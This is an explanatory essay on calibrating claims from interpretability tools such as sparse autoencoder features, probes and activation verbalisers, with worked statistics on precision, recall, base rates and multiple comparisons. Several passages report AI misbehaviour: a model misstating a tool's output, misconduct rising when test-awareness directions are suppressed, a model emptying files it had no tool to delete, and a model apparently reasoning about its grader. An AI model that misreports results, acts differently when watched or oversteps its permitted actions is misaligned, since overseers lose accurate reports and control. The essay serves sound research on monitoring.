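# How strongly to state interpretability findings that rest on partial or weak matches

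## What interpretability tools report, and when a match is partial or weak

Interpretability research studies the insides of trained neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. A large language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell what the model has learned just by reading them. Researchers therefore build tools that turn some of these numbers into findings a person can understand, such as that one unit responds to French text, that another stands for deception, or that the model represented a conversation as a test. To reach such a finding, someone compares the tool's output, which is either numbers or text generated from numbers, with a concept people already have and reports a match. The match is seldom complete. A feature may fire on some lies but not others, and a classifier may do only slightly better than guessing. How firmly a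 researcher can state the finding depends on what the tool measured and how close the match is.

### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The activation encodes what the model has computed so far, such as the language of the text or the likely next word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this information is rich, but the raw numbers are opaque to a human reader. Single entries in the list rarely correspond to anything a person would name, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list. A single number measures how strongly an activation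 points along a direction. When that number is high, researchers say that the feature the direction represents "fires".

Most claims about features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, the $d_i$ are the directions, and $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ fires on this token. Training favors a small error in the rewriting and as few active features as possible. It uses no list of concepts, so the features come out as numbered directions that somebody has to name.

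Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a developer's report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, describes how this naming works. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature fires strongly and at the output words that its direction makes more likely. A language model wrote most of the labels from such material, and people labelled selected features by hand. For example, a feature that fired on false statements and made-up terms, and promoted words like "fraud", was labelled "fake or suspicious content". A label is therefore a guess about a feature's meaning, based on a sample of its behaviour. The dictionary can also lack a feature for the concept that a researcher cares about, a gap that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call unpredictable.

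To build a probe, researchers start with a concept, such as deception. They collect, say, a thousand honest and a thousand deceptive statements, record the model's activations on each, and train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. They then test it on statements it has not seen. A good score means that the activations contain something that separates the two sets, though not necessarily deception. If the deceptive statements happen to be longer, the classifier could score well by detecting length.

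Attributions relate a model's output to its inputs or features. The common method ranks inputs or features by gradient, which is how much the output would change if one of them changed very slightly. An attribution graph extends this to a whole network of features, tracing which features fed into which others on the way to one particular output. In an intervention, researchers actually remove a feature, or add its direction to the activations at every token (called steering), and check whether the model behaves differently.

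The newest of these tools, the activation verbaliser, describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it alongside a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for a close reconstruction. The reconstructions recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable; the readable style comes from earlier training on ordinary summaries, and a penalty helps to preserve it. Verbalisers therefore confabulate. On a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme is usually right where the detail is wrong, and that claims which recur over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be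 true.

### Partial matches and weak matches

Suppose a research team has a feature labelled "deception" and runs it on 100 outright lies, 100 honest statements and 100 misleading omissions, which are statements that are literally true but leave out the one fact the listener needs. The feature fires on 90 of the lies, 2 of the honest statements and 3 of the omissions. This match is partial but not weak. The feature separates lies from honest statements well, but it misses nearly all the misleading omissions, which most people would also count as deception. A match is also partial if it shows only some of the signs that the claim predicts, as when a feature fires on the right inputs but removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

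A weak match has a different fault, which is that the tool does little better than a simple control. Suppose a probe for deception sorts 56 per cent of test statements correctly, while a classifier that sees only each statement's length sorts 54 per cent correctly. With 500 test statements, chance alone moves each percentage by about two points in either direction, so the gap may be due to chance. With 50,000 statements, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the match would still be weak because length alone predicts the answer nearly as well as the probe does.

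A match can easily be both partial and weak. A feature that fires on 12 of the hundred lies, 10 of the honest statements and none of the omissions is partial because it misses half the concept, and weak because it fires on few of the lies and on almost as many honest statements.

Partial and weak matches need different corrections. A partial match can be fixed by narrowing the claim. For example, the first feature fully supports the claim "this feature fires on outright lies." Precision and recall, the standard rates for scoring such a fit, show how much narrower the claim has to be. Narrowing the claim doesn't help with the probe's weak match, where readers need the size of the gap and the control's score. Many write-ups use a phrase like "may represent deception" for both cases, so readers can't tell which one the researcher found.

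Anthropic found a weak match in tests on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and worded its claim accordingly. The researchers had four features that seemed to relate to suspecting a test, including "fake or suspicious content". They collected ten responses to each of a hundred scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, then excluded the responses in which the model openly remarked that this looked like a test. In the remaining responses, they could use the features to distinguish good conduct from bad at a rate above chance. Anthropic stressed that the performance was "quite weak" and claimed only that the features account for a small but nonzero fraction of the variation.

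### Three questions in one sentence

Someone who writes "The deception feature fired, so the model was deceiving the user" is claiming that the feature's label is right, that the concept was present on this occasion, and that the model used it.

A label should describe a feature across all the texts on which it fires, and the strongest examples are a poor guide to that. In 2024 Anthropic published a report on features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, the most famous of which was named after the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on that report, argues that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time when the bridge feature fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The strongest examples of a "deception" feature might likewise all be lies, even if it fires mostly on negotiation,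 fiction or sarcasm.

Even if the label is right, the feature may misfire in a particular case. It may also fire correctly on something harmless. When Anthropic monitored features during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it documented in April 2026, the team had to discard whole groups of flagged transcripts because the model was only reading about deception, or writing a story in which a character invoked the concept, and was not deceiving any user.

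For some concepts, nobody can check whether a tool's description of a single transcript is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether a verbaliser detects a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. They acknowledged that there is no ground truth, because the model's beliefs can't be observed, so they compared groups of texts. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a test more often for evaluation transcripts than for real user traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote a scenario to be more realistic. This is decent evidence that the tool tracks something relevant across many texts, but it doesn't establish whether the description of any one transcript is correct.

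A model can also hold information that it doesn't use. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked whether text was positive or negative in tone. Other researchers later deleted the neuron and found that the network detected sentiment about as well as before. This result shows that an accurate label is little evidence of a neuron's importance. It doesn't prove that the network ignored the neuron, because other units may have carried the same information and compensated for the loss.

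A direction can also affect behaviour when its label is wrong. In another experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed directions they associated with suspecting a test, and for some directions the rate of misconduct rose from zero to as much as 8 or 9 per cent. Ten random feature directions of the same strength produced no misconduct, so the model's behaviour did depend on the suppressed directions. But Anthropic could not definitively rule out that these directions mix a representation of tests with one of ethical conduct, in which case the label is wrong.

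Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case that raises all three questions about deception features. Researchers gave the model a tool that returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. An initial look at the activations found features related to bugs and deception, and the team then investigated whether the model was deliberately misreporting the tool's output.

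An attribution graph indicated that the model had already computed 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and that this earlier result outcompeted the tool's when the model wrote its answer. On this evidence, intent to deceive did not produce the false report. Deception features did fire on the tokens that followed the wrong statement. A verbaliser described the same stretch of text as deceptive, and when the researchers let the model generate the user's next message, it produced doubts along the lines of "are you sure?". Anthropic concluded that the model inserted the number for innocent reasons and then recognised the discrepancy as misleading.

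The first half of that conclusion is better supported because it rests on a traced mechanism, though only for one schematic episode. The second half relies on a verbaliser that can confabulate and on imagined user replies, which would be stronger evidence alongside a count of how often the model imagines such doubts after a truthful report. Still, the team investigated separately what the features represented, when they were active and whether they caused the answer. If the team had stopped at the first look, it could have defended the sentence "deception features were active while the model misreported a tool" as literally true, but the sentence would have misled most readers.

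### Early warnings, and why the wording matters now

Leavitt and Morcos saw the sentiment neuron as one example of a wider habit of relying on striking pictures and neat labels, which give a feeling of understanding whether or not they are faithful to the network. They also thought many claims in the field were too vague for any result to count against them. They took one such claim, that neurons selective for a feature are the "foundation" of how networks function, and made it more testable in steps. The original claim is untestable because nobody can say what would make it false. A prediction that such neurons exist can be tested, but finding a few means little without knowing how many to expect by chance. A better version predicts that deleting them lowers the network's accuracy. The best version predicts that, on inputs containing the feature, accuracy falls more when the deleted neuron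 is more selective, and compares this with a rival hypothesis that the work is spread over many neurons. For deception, the same steps lead from "the model has a concept of deception" to a prediction of which answers will change, and by how much, when somebody removes the feature.

Four years later the dispute was about presentation. The researcher Stephen Casper had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, and in May 2024 he scored the Claude 3 Sonnet report against them. He praised the experiments but complained that the report showed hand-picked demonstrations, never compared SAEs with other ways of changing a model's behaviour, and described the results in far more general terms than the evidence supported. He also saw consequences outside the field, and pointed to a policy memo that treated the opacity of AI models as a solved problem. He wondered whether the work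 served safety or publicity.

Commenters disagreed with Casper. One blamed the memo on the investment firm behind it, since Anthropic's researchers had been clear that much remained to be done. The counter-argument was that it is reasonable to ask authors to write defensively when others are ready to misuse their sentences. Another commenter thought it valuable in itself to learn that the method works on a large model, which outsiders could not test. A third asked why the steering demonstrations did not count as a practical task, and Casper answered that nobody had fixed the desired changes in advance or measured them against a baseline. The commenters make a good case for the research but a weaker one for the general sentences, which were the target of Casper's complaint about wording.

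Since then, such sentences have begun to appear in safety assessments. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card of September 2025 was Anthropic's first to draw on tools from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic tracked features for deception, distress and awareness of tests across some of the model's training transcripts, and the testing in that card informed the decision to release the model. Anthropic extended the monitoring in the Mythos Preview card and reported, among other things, signs that the model was thinking about its grader. It again cited interpretability analyses in its alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5.

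Outsiders can hardly check such findings without the model's weights, the SAE and the transcripts, so they have to rely on the wording. In one episode from the Mythos Preview card, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, and a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated as it did so. Anthropic then described an implied restriction that the model "internally represents as morally wrong". Whether a reader should accept that inference from the feature depends first on how well the label fits it.

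## Measuring how well a feature fits its label

Researchers can partly test whether a label such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fits its feature by counting. They collect texts, decide which contain the concept, and record where the feature fires. The label fits if the feature fires where the concept appears and nowhere else. The main difficulty is choosing the texts and what to count, because a lenient choice of either can give a poor label a high score.

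### From firings to a score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual pipeline. A language model writes a label from passages on which the feature fires, and then a language model uses that label to predict which new passages the feature will fire on. The better the predictions, the higher the label's interpretability score. The score also depends on which passages are in the test, so a score near 1 does not prove that the label is good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of 0.87 for random baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs.

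Before counting anything, the researcher has to choose an activation threshold and a unit of text. If every activation above zero counts as firing, the count will include many faint firings that a higher threshold would remove. The unit matters because features fire on tokens, but deception is a property of a statement or a whole conversation. If one firing token is enough to count a text, longer texts have more chances to be counted.

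Let $A$ be the set of test texts on which the feature fires and $C$ the set in which the concept is present. Treating the feature as a detector of the concept, the standard scores are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

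Precision falls when the feature fires on texts without the concept, and recall falls when it doesn't fire on texts with the concept. F1 combines the two and lies closer to the lower one. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of texts where the feature fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It equals $F_1/(2 - F_1)$, so IoU and F1 always rank competing labels in the same order.

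The feature discussed earlier fires on 90 of 100 outright lies, 3 of 100 misleading omissions and 2 of 100 honest statements. With the label "deception", its precision is 93/95, or 0.98, but its recall is only 93/200, or 0.47. F1 is 0.63 and IoU is 0.46. With the label "outright lies", precision drops to 0.95 while recall rises to 0.90, which brings F1 to 0.92 and IoU to 0.86. The narrower label describes the same feature much better.

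Some papers instead treat the label as a predictor of the feature, with the feature's firings as the ground truth, which swaps precision and recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses this convention, so what it calls recall is precision in the formulas above. F1 and IoU are the same under both conventions.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a unit in an image model that fires only on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the dogs and the cat. With the unit as the detector, four candidate labels score as follows:

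| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every picture on which the unit fires fits both labels. People rely on precision alone when they check a label by looking at firing examples and asking whether it suits them, which Oikarinen and colleagues think is perhaps the most common way of evaluating labels. Recall alone doesn't penalize a label for being too narrow. It gives "dog", "cat" and "pet" full marks, although two of the three pictures that make the unit fire are not cats. Tests that generate new examples from the label and check whether the unit fires on them tend to have the same fault, because they don't check what else makes it fire.

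To find out which scores avoid both faults, they took units with a known correct label and damaged the label. In one test, they randomly deleted half of the places where the concept was marked as present, which made the label too narrow. In the other, they marked random extra inputs until the concept was marked twice as often, which made the label too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell for more than 90 per cent of units in each test, both on real units from vision and language models and on simulated ones.

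Of 18 scores, five passed both tests: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. Precision by itself fell for no units when the label became too broad, and recall by itself fell for only 46 per cent of the real units when the label became too narrow. Accuracy and Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, failed both tests.

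Scores for how well a feature fits its label fail mostly on rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in 10 of 10,000 texts and a feature fires on exactly those 10. If the label wrongly covers 10 more texts, F1 drops from 1 to 0.67, but accuracy only drops from 100 to 99.9 per cent, because the thousands of texts where the concept is absent and the feature doesn't fire still count as correct. SAE training pushes features to fire rarely, so a score that fails on rare concepts is a poor choice for SAE features.

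In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect labels for units whose function they knew, such as the output units of a classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked the correct labels above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU each reached 0.81, and precision alone reached 0.67. They treat their damage tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes may still be inadequate. Readers also need precision and recall alongside F1 to tell whether a label is too broad or too narrow. A feature with precision 1 and recall 0.5 needs a narrower label, while one with precision 0.5 and recall 1 needs a broader label, yet both have the same F1.

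### Strongest examples and close negatives

Many published features come with a list of the texts on which they fire most strongly. This list leaves out weaker firings, which can be very different, as with Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature. The label is also usually written from the same list, in which case checking the label against it only tests whether the writer summarised the list correctly. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate data for writing and testing labels, but a new set of top examples would still leave out the weaker firings and any texts that fit the label but didn't make the feature fire.

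A common compromise is to test a label on a mix of the strongest examples and random ones. The random examples rarely come near the concept, so they do little to expose a label that is too broad. If a feature responds to pets and most random pictures show buildings and furniture, the label "animal" rules those pictures out as well as "pet" does. Oikarinen and colleagues drew half of their sample from the strongest firings and half at random, then doubled the number of examples the label covered. Correlation, which otherwise passes both tests, fell for only 60 per cent of units. The research group EleutherAI raised the same objection to its own scoring methods for language models, where random counterexamples give only a weak signal.

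In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test labels on close negatives, which are sentences that don't activate the feature but resemble ones that do. They find these sentences by similarity search. If a label also describes the close negatives, it is too broad. They report that machine-written labels tend to be too broad, and that this test exposes biases in existing methods. EleutherAI instead finds hard cases by using features whose directions are close to that of the feature being tested.

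A feature's precision can drop sharply when it is tested on close negatives, which are texts that resemble the concept without containing it. If a deception feature fires on 90 of 100 lies and 2 of 100 plain facts about geography, its precision is 0.98. If the geography facts are replaced with 100 court reports about fraud and the feature fires on 40 of them, its precision is 0.69, even though the feature, threshold and lies are the same. A precision figure can therefore mean very little without a description of the negatives.

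### A random sample of public labels

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, needed reliable labels to train a tool that describes features directly from their directions. Before relying on the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse features, they inspected 200 of them by hand. These labels belonged to a random sample of features from one SAE in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection for its open Gemma 3 models. This SAE reads layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter model and has about 262,000 features.

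For 155 of the 200 features, the strongest examples were too mixed to show a coherent pattern. Of the remaining 45, the label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. This means 11.5 per cent of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. If we allow only for sampling error, the share for the whole SAE is roughly 8 to 17 per cent.

Because the sample was random, the result generalises to this SAE, to the extent that other readers would agree on what counts as coherent. Extending it to other layers or models would require further checks. It also doesn't measure how likely a feature in a published paper is to have a good label, since researchers seldom publish features picked at random. Meng and colleagues noticed that good pairs of feature and label were more common at the start of the dictionary, so results can differ between parts of the same SAE. A feature with incoherent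 examples may still have a consistent effect on the model's output that its strongest input texts don't reveal.

Because the check relied on the strongest examples, a feature could pass without activating on most texts that contain its concept. The main experiment in the same paper was similarly lenient. A language model judged whether the new tool's descriptions agreed with filtered Neuronpedia labels, and for the best version it found agreement on 52 to 81 per cent of features, depending on the test set. But it was instructed to accept a description that was a subset or superset of the reference, so "dog" and "animal" would both have counted as agreeing with "pet". Meng and colleagues state that agreement does not establish correctness.

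### Reasoning features put to the test

*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding study of whether features that researchers associate with reasoning fit that label. Researchers usually find such features by comparing texts that reason step by step with ordinary texts and picking the features that fire more on the former. Ma, Liang and colleagues suspected that many of these features respond to words like "wait" and "let", which are common in written reasoning.

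They worked with six open models and 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average activations on reasoning text and ordinary text divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. In the main experiments the average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, which is a real but modest separation. If activations followed a bell curve, a feature with a $d$ of 0.8 would activate more strongly on a random reasoning text than on a random ordinary text about 71 per cent of the time.

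The researchers next used token injection. For each candidate feature, they found the words that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Adding a word such as "wait" does not turn that text into reasoning, yet between 45 and 90 per cent of the features fired more. This range includes small effects, from $d = 0.2$ upwards, and counts each feature by its strongest response to any of several ways of inserting words. Across the 14 combinations in the main experiments, 23 to 66 per cent of the features showed large effects, with a $d$ of at least 0.8.

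For the features that injection did not affect, the researchers asked Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each one detects and to write counterexamples. Some counterexamples used the suspected pattern without any reasoning, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. These counted as false positives if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. Others paraphrased reasoning texts, keeping the logic but changing the style, and counted as misses if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three false positives and three misses. Of 248 features, none passed as a genuine reasoning feature, and 236 received the verdict "confound" with high confidence.

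Ma and colleagues also offer a reason to expect this outcome. They model an activation on reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread over $k-1$ other directions, which stands for the many forms that reasoning can take. SAE training penalises active features with some weight $\lambda$. In this simplified setting, the penalty sets every component smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue survives if $a$ is larger than that. But each component of the varied part has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so with enough directions nearly all of them vanish, even if together they are larger than the cue. The calculation assumes an ideal dictionary and leaves out how real SAEs train, so it makes the explanation plausible without proving it.

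The zero out of 248 reflects whether a determined search found counterexamples for each feature. It doesn't measure how often those features go wrong on ordinary text, and a feature with a precision of 0.95 could fail such a search. To judge how harsh the test is, it would help to know how many uncontroversial features, such as those for French text, would survive the same ten rounds. The definition was also strict by design, since a feature had to ignore reasoning phrases altogether and stay stable when the style changed.

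A small steering experiment adds little evidence. The researchers amplified three top features in one model and measured its accuracy on two benchmarks. In the abstract, they call the changes minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They don't regard steering as a reliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

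The study supports treating a verbal cue as the first explanation to rule out when somebody selects a feature because it fires more on reasoning text. As Ma and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the models lack internal reasoning, or that no group of features represents it. The title and plain-language summary of their paper's ICML 2026 version fit the evidence well. The title is a question, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, and the summary advises caution about claims that a single feature represents reasoning.

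### How much a feature misses

Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires texts that contain the concept whether or not the feature fires on them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a kind of recall without using a label. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature fires and had it write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. This measures recall only on texts close to those the feature already responds to.

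In an SAE with a million features for the small model Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new passages were the problem, people compared them with the originals without knowing which was which. They rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to trigger a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent for actual examples. One known cause of such gaps is absorption, where a general feature such as "maths" doesn't fire because a more specific one, such as "algebra", fires instead.

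Those 82 features are only 6 per cent of the well-scoring ones, which is encouraging. However, Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and kept 2,061, after dropping rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened example texts. They acknowledge that this may favour simple features. The filter may also help to explain why 65 per cent of the features they kept had a high interpretability score, while Meng and colleagues found a coherent pattern and an accurate label in only 11.5 per cent of theirs. The two teams also used different SAEs, and Tian's team relied on an automated score while Meng's read the examples.

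In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied rare features in TopK SAEs, which score all features on each input and keep only the $k$ highest. They measured the probability that a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. In SAEs for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, features active on at least half of all inputs almost always stayed active. Features active on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of inputs stayed active 65 per cent of the time in a small SAE with $k = 32$, and 58.5 per cent of the time in one four times as wide with $k = 128$. On a larger, held-out collection of texts, the figure for the wide SAE was only 46.7 per cent.

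Varying the width and $k$ separately showed that nearly all of the decline came from $k$. When $k$ is larger, the scores around the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a feature out of the top $k$. One feature dropped from rank 128, the last place within the cutoff, to rank 155 after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. The SAE's reconstruction error, the standard measure of its quality, fell over the same range even as rare features became less reliable.

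The direction of the effect seems more general than its size. Rare features also became less stable in larger SAEs for two newer models, but the drops were small, from 0.67 to 0.65 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.99 to 0.93 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Other SAE designs use different cutoffs, so the mechanism may not apply to them. The measurement also averaged activations over each text before applying the SAE, whereas people usually read features token by token. Huang and colleagues point out that a feature for a particular word should stop firing when the paraphrase drops that word, so a lost firing isn't always an error. But a feature labelled "deception" should keep firing if the paraphrase keeps the meaning. If such a feature is rare and doesn't fire on a given transcript, that is weak evidence that the concept was absent.

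### The figures a claimed match needs

To judge a claim that a feature matches a concept, a reader needs the threshold for firing, the precision, the recall, a description of the negatives, and the frequency of the concept in the test set. These fit into a sentence or two. For the deception feature, one could write: "Counting any activation above zero as firing, the feature detects outright lies with precision 0.95 and recall 0.90. The test set held 100 lies, 100 misleading omissions and 100 honest statements." The reader can then see that a third of the statements were lies, and that the negatives included omissions, which are close to lies, but no fiction or reports about fraud. Lies are presumably much rarer in ordinary conversations, so the feature's precision would be lower there.

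## Base rates and coincidental matches

Unlike precision, recall and the false positive rate carry over from a test set to material where the concept is rarer, because recall depends only on the texts that contain the concept and the false positive rate only on those that don't. With these two rates, anyone can work out the precision for any base rate using Bayes' rule:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

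The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1/999. The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the feature, and the posterior odds are the odds after it has fired. The likelihood ratio of a firing is the feature's recall divided by its false positive rate.

Suppose a feature has a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80. If half the passages in a test set contain the concept, 98.8 per cent of the feature's firings are correct. If only one passage in 1,000 contains it, 7.4 per cent are correct. In that case, 100 of every 100,000 passages contain the concept, and the feature fires on 80 of them. It also fires on 999 of the other 99,900, so only 80 of its 1,079 firings are correct.

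At this base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.08 per cent for half of the firings to be correct. Few test sets are large enough to demonstrate a rate that low. A feature that fires on none of 100 negatives could still have a false positive rate of 2 or 3 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 0.08 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,750 negatives with no firings.

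Raising the activation threshold lowers the false positive rate, but it also lowers recall. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyzes a similar trade-off in systems that flag people who match enough attributes of a profile. Requiring more matches cuts false alarms very quickly, but past a certain point the system also starts to miss real targets, and precision may then improve slowly or level off.

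### Reverse inference in brain imaging

Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack described an "epidemic" of what he called reverse inference. Researchers scan people during a task, see activity in a brain region that earlier studies found active during some mental process, and conclude that the task engages that process. In one of his examples, researchers found more activity in the striatum when rats suckled their pups than when rats received cocaine. Because other studies had linked the striatum to reward, they concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

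This reasoning isn't deductively valid, because other processes may activate the same region. Poldrack argued that it still provides some evidence, and that the amount depends mainly on how selectively the region responds to the process. To show how much, he took the common inference from activity in Broca's area to language processing. He searched BrainMap, a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from published papers, for activity within a 20-millimetre cube in that area:

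| | Language study | Other study |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19 per cent of the language comparisons and 8.5 per cent of the others, so the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{166/869}{199/2353} \approx 2.3$$

If the prior probability of language processing is 0.50, activity in the region raises it to 0.69. By a convention that Poldrack cites, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. He also notes that researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that their task doesn't directly manipulate, where the prior is lower. If the prior is 0.10, the same activity raises the probability only to 0.20.

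The size of the region also matters. The ratio was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. In a standard brain atlas, Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so many inferences of this kind are probably weak. Poldrack later restated the principle in terms of how often a region is active overall. If many different mental processes activate it, its activity adds little evidence for any one of them.

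Inferring deception from a feature labelled "deception" is the same kind of inference. The deception feature from the earlier example fired on 90 per cent of lies but also on 40 per cent of court reports about fraud. If a text must be either a lie or such a report, the feature's firing favours a lie with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, about the same as for activity in Broca's area. Poldrack also complained that the database's categories, such as "language" or "memory", were much coarser than current theories of the mind. The label "deception" is similarly coarse if it covers lying, reading about lies and writing a villain's dialogue.

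The parallel is weaker for measuring selectivity. Poldrack had to rely on studies that others had published and entered in a database, and he listed the resulting selection bias as an open question. Researchers with access to a model can run it on a million texts they choose and count how often a feature fires. Since SAE features fire rarely, many may also be much more selective than a cube of brain tissue.

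A second laboratory can find Broca's area again, but it may not find the same SAE feature. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare interpretability with neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* and point out that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Individual features may differ between independently trained SAEs even when the broader subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A likelihood ratio measured for one feature therefore applies only to that feature in that dictionary and has to be measured again for a new SAE.

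### Matches that come from searching

The calculations so far assume that the researcher chose the feature before testing it. Usually the researcher searches a whole dictionary for features that match a concept, and the best of several thousand candidates can look impressive by luck. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, none of them related to the concept, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the test by luck. The expected number of false matches is $16{,}384 \times 0.0001 \approx 1.6$. If the features pass or fail independently, the chance of at least one false match is

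$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{16{,}384} \approx 0.81$$

The expected number of false matches is 1.6 whether or not the features are independent, but the 81 per cent chance of at least one assumes independence. If the features came in groups of ten exact copies, that chance would drop to 15 per cent, but any false match would come with nine others. A researcher could easily mistake ten matching features for strong confirmation.

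*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports a search through an SAE's 16,384 features for any that favoured one class of prompt, using 85 prompts from several classes, including paradoxes. One feature fired on 9 per cent of the paradox prompts and on no others. With only 85 prompts in total, that is seven prompts at most. A feature that fires on so few prompts will sometimes fire on only one class by chance, and the search covered thousands of features. Even a feature chosen in advance, with a false positive rate of 3.5 per cent, would fire on none of the other prompts at least one time in twenty. The author acknowledges selecting and displaying the features on the same 85 prompts, and calls them "correlational candidates, not established semantic detectors", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

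Researchers often make more comparisons than the size of the dictionary suggests. A researcher may try four layers, five ways of choosing which tokens to read, and three firing thresholds, which makes 60 versions of the test. If every feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching by coincidence in each version, the expected number of false matches rises from 1.6 to 98, although many of these will be the same feature passing in several versions. The published text may mention only the version that worked. Labeling creates more chances for a false match, because a researcher who hasn't fixed the concept in advance can look at the strongest features and choose a description that fits them.

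*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that when the data don't distinguish between several explanations, the risk of settling on a spurious one grows with the number and complexity of the candidates. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that showed apparent responses to photographs because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

### Correcting for the number of tests

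Statistical corrections start from a p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if there is no real association. The usual threshold of 0.05 is far too lenient for a large search. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at this threshold, which produce three false positives on average when there are no real associations. By the same arithmetic, 16,384 tests produce about 819.

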